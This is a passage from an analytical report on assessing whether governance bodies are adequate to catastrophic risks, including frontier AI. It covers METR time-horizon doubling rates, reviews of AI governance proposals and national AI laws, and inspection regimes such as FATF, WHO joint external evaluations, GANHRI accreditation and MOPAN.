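HSE wrote its limit for single industrial sites, and extending it to an accident 200,000 times larger is questionable. The table still shows how much the result depends on *T*. Two assessors who agree on every fact about a hazard could reach opposite verdicts on the same body because they took their limits from different sources. *T* also depends on what people gain from the activity. The public may tolerate some risk from a power station because it supplies electricity, but the people who bear a global risk may not be the ones who benefit.

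Frontier AI usually has no existing *T* to adopt. Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger specific safeguards, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains. These thresholds do not show how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place. Many organisations also consider marginal risk, which is how much a new model changes the risk relative to a baseline. If the baseline is the models already on the market, each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps rising.

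### Comparing a body's speed with the hazard's

A body also has to keep up with a growing hazard. To check this, an assessor can divide the length of the body's decision or reporting cycle by the time the hazard takes to double. If an epidemic doubles every five days and the responsible committee meets every 30, cases double six times between meetings, so 100 cases become 6,400. A yearly meeting would be fast enough for a hazard that doubles every 20 years.

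The best-known measure of AI's growth comes from METR, a research group in Berkeley that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The paper found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

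More recent estimates show faster growth. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a similar figure, four months. The table shows how much the horizon would grow during a yearly cycle at several published rates.

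| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR, models since 2019) | 1.9 | 3.6 times |
| 131 days (METR, models since 2023) | 2.8 | 7 times |
| Four months (Newsroom America) | 3 | 8 times |
| 89 days (METR, models since 2024) | 4.1 | 17 times |

A body that reports once a year, as the UN's scientific panel on AI does, would therefore face models with about eight times the horizon by its next report. If it publishes four months after gathering its evidence, that evidence will be 16 months old, or four doublings out of date, when the next report appears. To act within one doubling, the body would have to complete the whole cycle, from evidence to decision, within four months.

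These measurements are uncertain, especially for the most capable models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could not easily put an upper limit on its ability. In a note on modelling choices, METR (2026) added that errors in the estimated length of tasks might justify cutting the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%. If every horizon were overestimated by the same proportion, the doubling time would be unchanged, but if longer horizons were overestimated by a larger proportion,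 progress would look faster than it is.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the tasks are too tidy. By his calculation, models at OpenAI reach 80% success only on real research tasks of about 16 minutes, while extrapolations from METR's data suggest tasks 33 times as long. He also finds that the horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predict. Only the slower growth affects the number of doublings in a year, because the 33-fold gap concerns the level of ability.

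Growth was still quick, judging by OpenAI's own figures. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it reached 35% in October, higher than the March rate on tasks half as long. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of task that agents could handle at a modest 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. A yearly cycle would then span nearly two doublings, even on real work.

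Growth could also speed up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If time horizons across the industry began growing faster by the same factor, a four-month doubling time would fall to about two months. But this evidence comes from one company, and Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

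A longer time horizon does not necessarily mean greater danger. Newsroom America reports that in METR's tests in November, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. An agent that is strong at coding may therefore still be weak at work that needs judgement. Nobody has shown that expected deaths double whenever the horizon does. If they did, expected deaths in the example would grow from 10,000 to 80,000 a year over three doublings. A body that still removed 99% would leave 800 a year, eight times the limit, and would need to remove almost 99.9% to meet the limit.

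### When nobody knows the probability

The main objection to these calculations is that nobody knows *p* or *L* for a disaster that has never happened. Aircraft engineers can test components and study millions of flights, but even well-informed people disagree widely about the risks from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, who sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Most experts who worry about such extreme risks expect them a few years later, and others dispute the premises.

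Some of the relevant evidence is also secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

One way to handle an uncertain probability is to use a range of estimates. If a disaster would kill 10 million people and the limit is an average of 100 deaths a year, a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 requires no reduction in risk, 1 in 10,000 requires a 90% reduction, and 1 in 100 requires 99.9%. A range this wide cannot justify a precise target, but it may still settle some cases. If every estimate that an adviser takes seriously is above 1 in 10,000, a body that removes 66% of the risk is inadequate, because each estimate requires a reduction of more than 90%.

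Another option is to plan for the worst case, regardless of its probability. This helps with practical questions such as how much food or vaccine to store. It works less well as a test of adequacy, because one can always imagine a worse case. As *L* grows, the required share approaches 100% and every body fails the test. To avoid this, someone has to rule out the far-fetched cases, which requires judging how probable they are.

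It is often more useful to solve the formula for the value of *p* above which the body is inadequate, which is *T*/(*L*(1 − *e*)). For the chain of four 90% steps, this is about 1 in 34,000 a year. A government that wants to rely on such a body then has to argue that the true probability is lower. People who cannot agree on a value of *p* may still agree on whether it is above or below 1 in 34,000.

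This still requires an estimate of *e*, which is hard to get for a body that has never faced the disaster. To be 95% confident that a step fails less than once in 400 attempts, an assessor would need to see about 1,200 successes in a row. A body that dealt with one real alarm a year would take about 1,200 years to produce them. Drills can provide more attempts, but they are good evidence only if they resemble the emergency.

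## Reviews of what charters, treaties and proposals provide on paper

Even a body with no track record usually has a charter, treaty or written proposal, and reviewers can check whether that text gives the body the means to do its job. They list the functions needed to manage the risk, collect the relevant texts, and record whether any text covers each function and how strongly.

The strength of a provision matters as much as whether it exists. Suppose one treaty asks governments to try to share information about laboratory accidents, while another obliges them to report every accident within 72 hours and lets inspectors visit the site. A reviewer who checked only whether each treaty covers reporting would rate them equally, but only the second contains a duty, a deadline and a way to check compliance. Reviewers have recorded such differences in several ways, from written summaries to scores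 between 1 and 5.

### Coverage and gaps in eight hazards

Rhodes and Kemp wrote their survey for the Global Challenges Foundation in 2019, and it reappeared as a book chapter in 2024. It covers eight hazards, plus inequality and ecological collapse, which make societies more vulnerable to those hazards. They looked at treaties and international organisations, as well as expert networks, campaign groups and companies, because in some fields these groups do most of the governing. For each hazard, they summarised what the existing arrangements cover and what they leave out. They intended the survey to be representative rather than exhaustive.

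| Hazard | What arrangements covered in 2019 | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Arms reduction, non-proliferation, testing, safeguards | Preparation for a large nuclear war and response to it |
| Climate change | Science, emission cuts, adaptation, loss and damage | Extreme warming, tipping points, fossil fuel extraction |
| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | Natural disease, accidents and deliberate misuse | Verification for biological weapons, national capacity to contain outbreaks |
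| Asteroid impact | Detection, tracking, research on deflection | Preparation for an impact |
| Super-volcanic eruption | Monitoring and data sharing among researchers | Any organisation with a mandate, standard alert levels, preparedness |
| Solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) | Non-binding decisions, a treaty on military uses | Binding rules for civilian research and use |
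| AI | Expert research and campaigns | International law on cyberwarfare, autonomous weapons and the most capable AI |
| Unknown risks | Some surveillance that might pick up new threats | Established arrangements for identifying them |

Rhodes and Kemp conclude that international law covers nuclear weapons and climate change, but usually inadequately. The institutions often lack clear means of enforcement and have largely failed to stop states from leaving the effort to others. Nuclear treaties have helped reduce arsenals, but probably not far enough to prevent an all-out war from causing a nuclear winter, in which harvests would fail around the world. The Paris Agreement does not mention fossil fuels, and none of the main climate treaties has a dedicated mechanism for responding quickly if a tipping point approaches.

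The amount of governance does not match the likelihood of a disaster. The survey puts super-volcanic eruptions at about one every 17,000 years and globally catastrophic asteroid impacts at about one every several hundred thousand years. Yet governance of volcanic risk is even more limited than governance of asteroid risk. One reason may be that a space agency could deflect an asteroid, but nobody knows how to prevent an eruption. A body for super-eruptions would have to concentrate on warning, food supplies and emergency response.

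The general disaster system is weakest in those functions at this scale. The UN has an office for disaster risk reduction and a framework of targets that runs to 2030, but both focus on smaller natural hazards. An asteroid, a super-eruption and a nuclear winter could all cool the planet and ruin harvests. A simple count of the gaps in the table would therefore count the same gap three times, although a single body that could organise food supplies after such a shock would fill it in all three rows.

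Rhodes and Kemp base their climate verdict on more than documents. They cite central projections of roughly 2.6 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100 on the emissions path of the time, which is evidence that the treaties were not achieving their aim. There is no comparable ongoing measurement for nuclear war or advanced AI, so a document review can show that nobody has a certain power more easily than it can show that an existing power will fail when needed. Document reviews also miss what governments keep secret. Rhodes and Kemp could not assess how far intelligence agencies share information about emerging risks, although they thought this might be a vital part of the system.

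### AI in 2019 and since

On AI, the survey concentrates on cyberwarfare, lethal autonomous weapons and what researchers then called high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Rhodes and Kemp describe the development of such AI as "ungoverned" and as the most neglected area of international AI law. Companies' own policies and groups of experts had taken the place of international law. Rhodes and Kemp cite a 2017 survey which found that only 15 of 45 projects working towards such AI were directly involved in safety research.

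Governance of cyberwarfare was little better. NATO members had endorsed a non-binding manual on how international law applies to it, and six countries belonged to a separate agreement on information security. The International Telecommunication Union held yearly summits on AI, but its powers covered only telecommunication systems such as radio infrastructure. ISO had a committee on AI standards but no mandate to deal with these dangers on its own. In 2019, a reviewer who counted the organisations active on AI would have found quite a lot of governance, but almost none of it applied to catastrophic uses.

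Since then, legislators have closed part of the gap within their own territories. The European Union has had rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2025, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risks, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires safety measures for high-performance AI, defined partly by whether training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

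International progress has been weaker. The UN set up an advisory body in 2023, and in 2024 the Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Companies made voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, but the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit the following year. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that many researchers find these efforts insufficient because advanced AI development still lacks the oversight that other high-risk sectors face. A developer in Europe or South Korea can no longer be called ungoverned. Internationally, AI has moved closer to where the survey placed climate change, with institutions that cover it but cannot make anyone comply.

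### Functions that no international body performs

Ho and colleagues started from eight functions that AI may require and asked who performs them. They reviewed existing organisations and proposals, then grouped the functions into four model institutions. The table rearranges their map, which describes the situation in 2023.

| Function | International efforts in 2023 | Model institution |
|---|---|---|
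| Safety research | None listed | AI Safety Project |
| Consensus on opportunities and risks | OECD, G7, International Telecommunication Union, Global Partnership on AI | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Building frontier AI | None listed | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Widening access to AI | None listed | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Safety standards | ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
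| Help with implementing standards | None listed | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Monitoring compliance | None listed | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Control of inputs such as chips | Export controls on semiconductors | Advanced AI Governance Organization |

Five of the eight functions had no international effort behind them. How serious each gap is depends on the aim. Ho and colleagues consider it sufficient to set standards and help implement them if governments only want to harmonise their regulations. They consider monitoring and control of inputs necessary if governments want to manage rivalry between states, and mark both as "maybe" for safe development and use. Under the same charter, a standards organisation could therefore be adequate for harmonising regulations and quite inadequate for managing rivalry.

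The filled cells also need careful reading. The entry for control of inputs refers to export controls by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which restrict sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. These controls may slow the spread of dangerous AI, but they are three governments' policies towards one country, not an international body that controls inputs on behalf of everyone.

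"Monitoring compliance" also covers very different powers. Under the Paris Agreement, governments report on themselves. The Financial Action Task Force and the International Civil Aviation Organization go further and check whether countries have adopted the right rules, and in some cases whether they enforce them. Under the strictest version, inspectors would visit large data centres, much as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. All three would earn a "yes" on the map, although a government could hide a dangerous project much more easily under self-reporting. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

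They make up for the map's lack of detail by discussing what might go wrong with each model. The governance organisation might set standards too slowly, fail to attract the countries that matter, or struggle to decide which AI systems to cover when billions of people already use AI. One remedy for low participation comes from aviation, where states close their airspace to flights from countries that lack international certification. States could similarly restrict imports of AI from countries the organisation has not certified.

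The scientific commission has a different problem, because research on the risks of advanced AI was sparse in 2023. By comparison, a recent assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change drew on 14,000 papers. Ho and colleagues think such a commission would be worthwhile in most circumstances but might not manage to build a consensus, a doubt that a tick in a table would not show. Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, companies that a governance organisation would oversee.

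A map like this depends on the quality of the comparisons behind it. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) complain that analysts have listed many institutions from other fields as models for AI governance but have seldom examined their relevance in detail.

Charlotte Stix's 2021 work on building institutions for AI governance divides the design of an institution into purpose (what it is for), geography (who takes part and where its rules apply) and capacity (its people and infrastructure). The map of functions deals almost entirely with purpose. Two bodies could look identical on it even if one had 500 inspectors and rules that covered every major AI developer, while the other had five inspectors and rules that covered none.

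### Nonexistent, insufficient or sufficient

In *Global Governance of AI*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, compares governance initiatives in a table. It marks each feature as "nonexistent", "insufficient for criteria" or "sufficient for criteria", so the table distinguishes missing provisions from inadequate ones. The institute justifies every mark except "nonexistent" in writing, so readers can challenge its reasoning.

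The features come from comparisons with international regimes for other technologies. There are seven:

- red lines, which prohibit practices such as AI that replicates itself or helps to develop weapons
- safety standards
- technical cooperation, including joint research and scientific consensus
- emergency response
- sharing of benefits
- compliance mechanisms
- institutional arrangements

The Future of Life Institute lists no existing initiatives under compliance mechanisms or emergency response, in a version of its page that still describes the UN's scientific panel on AI as forthcoming. It considers verification essential because states may refuse to join an agreement unless they can reliably check on one another without exposing their secrets. Devices built into AI chips might eventually make this possible. The institute notes that experts, states and international organisations have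 recommended dozens of designs for institutions, but that nobody has yet created any of them, except possibly the UN panel and a UN forum for dialogue. A panel that assesses evidence and a forum for discussion would still fall far short of the institute's requirement for institutions that implement and enforce international rules.

Counting how many features a proposal satisfies would be a poor way to judge it. The institute includes benefit sharing largely for feasibility, because countries behind the frontier are likely to make it a condition of taking part. If the few countries with leading developers agreed to strict inspections, their agreement might control dangerous models quite well even if it shared no benefits. An agreement with generous benefit sharing and no inspections would control them much less well, yet it would satisfy the same number of features.

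A three-grade scale can also put very different bodies in the middle grade. An inspectorate that could enter every data centre at a day's notice might be rated "insufficient", and so might one that could only ask companies to fill in a form. The choice of criteria matters too, particularly when the assessor has a proposal of its own. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Scorecard and Framework* (2023) compares other people's proposals for AI governance and puts forward the institute's own safety framework, which calls for AI companies to demonstrate that they meet safety standards, as drug makers and airlines must. That may well be the right policy, but an organisation campaigning for its own proposal can choose criteria that favour similar ones.

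### Scoring national policies from 1 to 5

Prabhakar and colleagues propose a much more detailed method for assessing national AI policy. They discuss seven countries (China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States) and the European Union. Evaluators assess a portfolio of all the relevant laws, strategies, budgets and official guidance at a stated cutoff date. They must list these documents before scoring anything, which prevents them from adding a flattering document after a poor result.

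The whole portfolio of rules matters because governments put them in different places. Britain has no general AI law and asks its existing regulators to apply five common principles, so a reviewer who looked only for an AI statute would find nothing. Japan has had an AI law since 2025. It lets the government request information and publicise failures to comply but sets no fines for companies, so a reviewer who checked only that the law exists would make Japan's system look stronger than it is.

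Evaluators score each item from 1 (a proper search finds no relevant provision) to 5 (the documents specify who does what and how). The framework has separate scales for whether a dedicated oversight body exists, how much independence and authority it has, what resources it has, and how well it coordinates with other agencies. This is the scale for independence and authority, slightly condensed.

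| Score | What the documents provide |
|---|---|
| 1 | No specified independence and no distinct legal authority over AI |
| 2 | Vague statements about impartiality or the need for authority, without structural guarantees or defined powers |
| 3 | Some measures for independence, such as a reporting structure, but limited or unclear authority for key actions such as investigations |
| 4 | Clear provisions for significant independence, and defined authority for key functions such as investigating and fining |
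| 5 | Strong guarantees of independence in the body's structure or in statute, and comprehensive authority to make rules, investigate and enforce |

The scale for resources is similar. A general reference to the need for expertise, along with some funding that does not match the task, earns a 3. A 5 requires long-term funding that is substantial and protected, high-level experts in the relevant fields, and plans to recruit, train and keep them.

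Scoring independence and authority together on a single five-point scale makes some bodies hard to place. A regulator that can fine companies and ban products, but whose head can be dismissed by a minister at any time, fits none of the five descriptions. It has too much power for a 1 or a 2 and too little independence for a 4. An assessor might give it a 3, the same score as a fairly independent institute with few powers, so assessors would do better to score the two qualities separately.

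The weights create a larger problem. The 25 criteria fall into five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and social and economic effects. Each category counts for 20% of the total. Feasibility has six criteria, and the one for institutions has four items, so independence and authority count for:

20% × 1/6 × 1/4 = 0.83%

A country could have excellent rules but nobody able to apply them and still score 4.87 overall, if it scored 1 on the four items about its oversight institutions and 5 on everything else. The implementation plan counts four times as much as independence simply because it is the only item under its criterion.

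Prabhakar and colleagues are aware that totals can mislead. They describe equal weights as a transparent starting point and advise readers to begin with the results for categories and criteria. In the example, the 1 for institutions would then be hard to overlook. An average also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but they point out that the scores are only ordered, so the first step may be smaller.

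The framework's rule for missing evidence deserves wider use. If evaluators cannot tell whether a provision exists, perhaps because a document is unavailable or lacks a reliable translation, they mark the item "not scorable" and leave it out of the average. Suppose a body scores 4 on three of the four institutional items, and evaluators cannot score the fourth, independence. Its average is 4, but it would be 3.25 if they treated the missing evidence as proof of absence and gave independence a 1. Leaving items out can raise a secretive government's score, so evaluators must also report what share of the items they could score.

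Prabhakar and colleagues leave full scoring of the eight jurisdictions to later work, in which several independent evaluators would measure how far they agree before discussing their differences. The paper's one worked example covers legal force. If evaluators consider only the main AI-specific documents, the EU and South Korea each score 5 because they have binding legislation, and Singapore scores 2 because its framework is voluntary. Singapore's guidance may still be clearer about what a company should do than a broadly worded law.

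They also state that the framework "does not estimate enforcement success or policy outcomes". The scores describe documents, so a well-drafted law can score highly even if officials rarely enforce it, and an institution that works well through informal practice can score badly. They suggest that later studies compare the scores with enforcement actions, budgets and incident records. Until someone does this, nobody will know whether bodies that score 4 manage risks better than those that score 3.

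### One inspectorate, four verdicts

The four reviews treat independence differently. Prabhakar and colleagues give it a scale. Ho and colleagues discuss it mainly in relation to the scientific commission, which they think needs a clear buffer between its experts and policymakers. Rhodes and Kemp have no separate category for it, but they want expert groups to disclose their funding and warn of political difficulties when one state or agency provides most of the money. The Future of Life Institute does not include independence among its seven features either, though it could come under institutional arrangements.

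Imagine an international AI inspectorate with an excellent charter. Governments cannot dismiss its board, its budget is fixed for ten years, and it can inspect data centres, make rules and fine companies. But two of the countries with leading AI developers have not joined. The table gives the verdict each review would probably reach. The last row applies a framework meant for national policy to an international body.

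| Review | Probable verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodes and Kemp | Covered, but inadequately | Key countries are missing |
| Ho and colleagues | Monitors compliance, with participation as a key challenge | It performs the function wherever it has members |
| Future of Life Institute | Compliance mechanisms exist, but may be insufficient | It cannot check developers in the two absent countries |
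| Prabhakar and colleagues | 5 for independence and authority | The charter guarantees both |

All four could be right, because they answer different questions. The 5 describes the inspectorate's position where its rules apply, while the verdict of inadequacy concerns how much of the risk those rules cover. If a single careless developer could cause a global disaster, the two countries' absence matters more than the quality of the charter, so an assessor should check membership before the board's protections. For a risk that stays within national borders, the order would be reversed.

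None of the four would show whether most of the inspectors were on secondment from the companies they inspect and hoped to return to them. Unless the charter regulates secondments, the arrangement would appear only in staff records and in how inspectors behave on site.

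## Official inspections and accreditation of public bodies

Inspectors can look beyond a body's charter to how it works in practice. Governments arrange outside checks on public bodies in many fields, including aviation. Some of these checks cover much of what an adequacy test needs to examine: mandate, powers, independence, funding and readiness for an emergency. Four of them assess human rights commissions, defences against money laundering, preparedness for outbreaks, and international organisations.

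### Accrediting human rights commissions

Many countries have a national human rights institution, usually a commission or an ombudsman, that investigates abuses and advises the government. The state it criticises also funds it and often appoints its head, so outsiders have good reason to ask how independent it is. They judge it by the Paris Principles, minimum standards that the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1993. To meet them, an institution needs, among other things, a broad mandate, independence from the government, and adequate resources and investigative powers.

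The inspectors come from other human rights institutions. GANHRI, their global alliance, has an accreditation committee made up of one fully accredited institution from each of four world regions, according to the UN Human Rights Council. The UN human rights office is the committee's secretariat, according to GANHRI's *NHRIs share experiences and insights on accreditation process* (2025).

An applicant sends the committee a statement of how it complies with the principles, and campaign groups can send reports that contradict it. The Asia Pacific Forum's *Guide to the international accreditation process* says that the forum, a regional network, advises its members on the questions the committee will probably ask but does not usually help them write the statement.

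The committee works mainly from documents, so the founding law matters a great deal. The ICC Sub-Committee on Accreditation's *General Observations*, which the committee issued before the alliance took its present name, require an institution to be established in the constitution or a law. An order from the executive does not make it permanent or independent enough, presumably because a minister can easily cancel the order.

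The committee recommends a grade, and GANHRI's Bureau makes the final decision, according to the Asia Pacific Forum's *Practical Guide to the Sub-Committee on Accreditation* (2019). An A means the institution complies fully with the principles, and a B means it complies partly. Institutions with an A can vote in GANHRI and speak in their own right at the UN Human Rights Council, so an institution that is downgraded from an A loses influence as well as prestige.

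Hungary's ombudsman lost its A status in 2022. The accreditation committee concluded that the office had not spoken out effectively on all human rights issues, including the treatment of ethnic minorities, LGBTI people, refugees and migrants. A reviewer who read only the office's founding law would have missed this problem, because it lay in how the office behaved.

### Grading laws and results separately

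The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and experts from its member governments inspect one another's countries. For Canada's latest evaluation, representatives of six members and one regional body visited for three weeks in November 2025. They held more than 80 sessions and interviewed roughly 700 people from government and business, according to *Canada's AML Report Card* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault.

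Inspectors give each country two sets of grades. The 40 grades for technical compliance show whether it has the laws, institutions and powers that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) recommends. Each can be compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. The 11 grades for effectiveness show how far the country achieves goals such as prosecuting money launderers, and each can be high, substantial, moderate or low. A moderate grade means that the country needs major improvements.

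FATF (2022) compared the two sets of grades in its review of 120 jurisdictions. The table shows the average share of grades in the top two levels.

| Group | Laws and institutions | Results |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Countries that belong only to FATF's regional partner bodies | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 jurisdictions | 76% | 21% |

The gap was especially wide for rules on identifying a company's real owners, which matter because criminals often hide money behind anonymous shell companies. About 52% of jurisdictions had adequate laws on this, but only 9% were at least substantially effective.

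These figures probably exaggerate the gap. FATF used updated grades for laws, which reflect changes countries made after their evaluation, but took the grades for results from the original reports. For example, the share of jurisdictions with satisfactory laws on assessing risks rose from just over 50% at the evaluation to 75% after follow-up. Some countries may also have become more effective since their evaluation, which the original grades would not show.

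Two evaluations published in 2026 avoid this problem because each country received both sets of grades at the same time. Türkiye earned satisfactory grades on 38 of the 40 recommendations but only three of the 11 outcomes, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ministry rules out gray-list risk after FATF review*. Canada earned satisfactory grades on 36 recommendations and six outcomes, according to Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026). The gap is therefore real in both countries, though much smaller in Canada.

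After an evaluation, a country has to report on its progress, more often if it did badly. Both Canada and Türkiye now have three years to carry out a list of priority reforms. FATF may also review the weakest performers more closely and put them on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. Under the rules described in its 2022 review, any one of these results could lead to such a review:

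- unsatisfactory grades on at least 20 of the 40 recommendations
- unsatisfactory grades on at least three of six key recommendations, such as the one on checking customers' identities
- low or moderate grades on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, including at least two lows
- low grades on at least six outcomes

A country rated moderate on all 11 outcomes would need major improvements in every one, but those ratings would not lead to a review. FATF could still review the country for another reason, such as a member nominating it because of a specific risk.

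### Scoring preparedness for outbreaks

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced Joint External Evaluations in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Until then, it had relied on countries to grade their own ability to detect and stop outbreaks, and many had probably graded themselves too generously.

WHO's *Joint External Evaluation* describes a process in which a country first assesses itself and an independent team then evaluates it with a standard tool. The tool covers 19 areas, grouped under prevention, detection, response, and a fourth category for other hazards and points of entry. National and international experts agree on a score from 1 to 5 for each indicator, according to the CDC, the US public health agency.

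The 2016 edition had an indicator for laboratory testing, based on ten core tests for diseases such as HIV and tuberculosis. Its five levels were as follows, slightly condensed.

| Score | Level | What the national laboratory system can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No capacity | None of the core tests |
| 2 | Limited capacity | One or two core tests |
| 3 | Developed capacity | Three or four core tests |
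| 4 | Demonstrated capacity | Five or more core tests |
| 5 | Sustainable capacity | Five or more, with a national system for procurement and quality assurance |

Two inspectors would probably give the same laboratory system the same score, because they only have to count the kinds of test it can run. They would be less likely to agree on a scale that uses words such as "adequate" or "significant". But the indicator doesn't measure how many samples a laboratory can handle, so a country could score 5 and still have far too few machines and technicians for a severe pandemic.

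A low score on a joint external evaluation carries no penalty. The government can use it to decide what to improve, and donors can use it to see where money would help most. By the end of May 2022, 116 countries had volunteered for an evaluation, according to WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool*. WHO revised the tool after COVID-19. The pandemic also gave researchers a chance to compare countries' scores with how they fared.

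### Assessing international organisations

The Multilateral Organisation Performance Assessment Network (MOPAN) comes closest to testing global governance bodies, because it assesses international organisations. Its members are 21 donor governments that want to know how well these organisations use the money they give. In 2025 it published assessments of five organisations, including UNESCO and the Asian Development Bank (MOPAN, 2026).

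Independent consulting firms carry out the assessments, supervised by MOPAN's secretariat. They review documents, interview staff, and survey governments and other partners that know the organisation well. An assessment typically takes 12 to 15 months. The assessors rate the organisation on 12 performance indicators, eight for how it runs itself and four for the results it achieves.

The earlier version of the method, set out in MOPAN (2020), gave priority to "function over form". For the eight indicators on how an organisation runs itself, assessors scored each element of good practice from 0 to 4, then averaged the scores. The score was 0 if no relevant policy existed, 1 if a policy existed but nobody applied it, and 4 if staff applied it in all cases.

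In the manual's sample assessment, an organisation scores 4, 2, 4 and 3 on four elements of its strategic plan. The average of 3.25 counts as "satisfactory", even though the organisation scored only 2 for its analysis of what it can do better than others, arguably the first thing to know before giving it a new task. In the version that MOPAN introduced in 2026, assessors still examine each element but no longer score it, and instead make an overall judgement and explain it in writing. This lets them give a serious fault the weight it deserves, though readers may find it harder to check how they reached the rating.

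MOPAN's assessors rate an organisation only on things within its influence. They describe its funding and internal governance, but do not rate them as such. If donors give an agency too little money and its managers have made reasonable efforts to deal with the shortfall, the assessors do not mark it down. That is fair to the managers, but it makes the ratings a poor guide to whether the agency is adequate to the risk it is meant to manage.

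MOPAN cannot force an organisation to change. UNESCO responded to an earlier MOPAN assessment with an ambitious reform programme. The 2025 assessment found that UNESCO had kept many of its commitments, but that work on staffing, field offices and internal controls remained unfinished. The *Evaluation Report* from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, which covered MOPAN's work between 2015 and 2021, recommended that MOPAN look for new ways to bring about change and help its members make more use of the assessments. The members could use their funding as leverage, since they provide most of the world's official aid to and through international organisations.

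### Consent, courtesy and cramming

Inspections usually depend on the consent of those inspected. Human rights institutions apply for accreditation, and countries volunteer for WHO's Joint External Evaluation. Those with the most to hide can stay away, so the average result may make things look better than they are. FATF discourages this by reviewing any jurisdiction that stays out of its regional bodies or does not allow timely publication of its results. That works because FATF can damage a country's standing with foreign banks, which WHO cannot do.

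Another solution is to assess countries without their consent. The Global Health Security Index, which ranks countries' preparedness, uses many of the same standards as the Joint External Evaluation, but countries cannot opt out, as the index's *Other Resources* page notes. Its researchers rely on public information, so they avoid the bias that comes from countries volunteering, but they miss what a visiting team could learn in a laboratory or an emergency room.

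Inspectors may also go easy on their hosts. The report on Tonga in WHO's *Joint external evaluation of the International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* (2025) thanks the country for its "warm hospitality" and commends every country that takes part. This courtesy does not prove that the scores were generous, but they could be, because a country's own experts have to agree to each score. MOPAN has a similar problem because the organisation being assessed helps choose who answers the survey. Peer review can also fail to prevent a disaster. Foreign experts reviewed Japan's nuclear regulator in 2007, four years before the Fukushima accident.

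FATF's grades show that peers can be strict. In its 2022 review, 97% of assessed countries were rated low or moderate for their effectiveness at preventing money laundering in the private sector. Only 3% of FATF's own members got the top grade for understanding and responding to their risks. But 82% of members were rated substantial or high on that outcome, against 19% of other countries. Most members are rich and have more experienced officials, which could explain the difference. The grades alone cannot show whether members were also more lenient with one another.

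Countries often prepare for inspections in a hurry. In a sample of 59 countries, FATF found that nearly two-thirds had completed their assessment of money laundering risks in the year before the inspectors arrived. About a third of those had finished in the final six months. This left many governments no time to act on the findings. The rush may still have done some good, since more than half of the countries had never assessed these risks before.

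Separate grades for laws and results offer some protection against last-minute reform, because a parliament can pass a law in a few months but investigators need years to build a record of successful cases. Australia extended its rules to lawyers, estate agents and other professions in November 2024, ahead of its 2026 evaluation, but postponed some requirements for checking customers' identities until 2029. Legal 500's *Out Of The Grey* (2026) therefore expected the country to struggle to demonstrate results, even though the new law had closed many technical gaps.

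Long intervals between reviews are harder to defend. GANHRI's committee reviews institutions every five years, according to the UN Human Rights Council. Canada went ten years between FATF evaluations. In that time, a hazard that doubles every two years would grow 32-fold. Reports also take months to publish. Canada's appeared ten months after the visit, and Tonga's almost nine.

Follow-up reports can fill part of the gap between evaluations, and FATF has shortened the cycle for its current round. Inspectors can also respond to events. GANHRI (2023) describes rule changes that let the alliance open a special review of any accredited institution, or suspend its status, if a change in circumstances may affect the institution's compliance.

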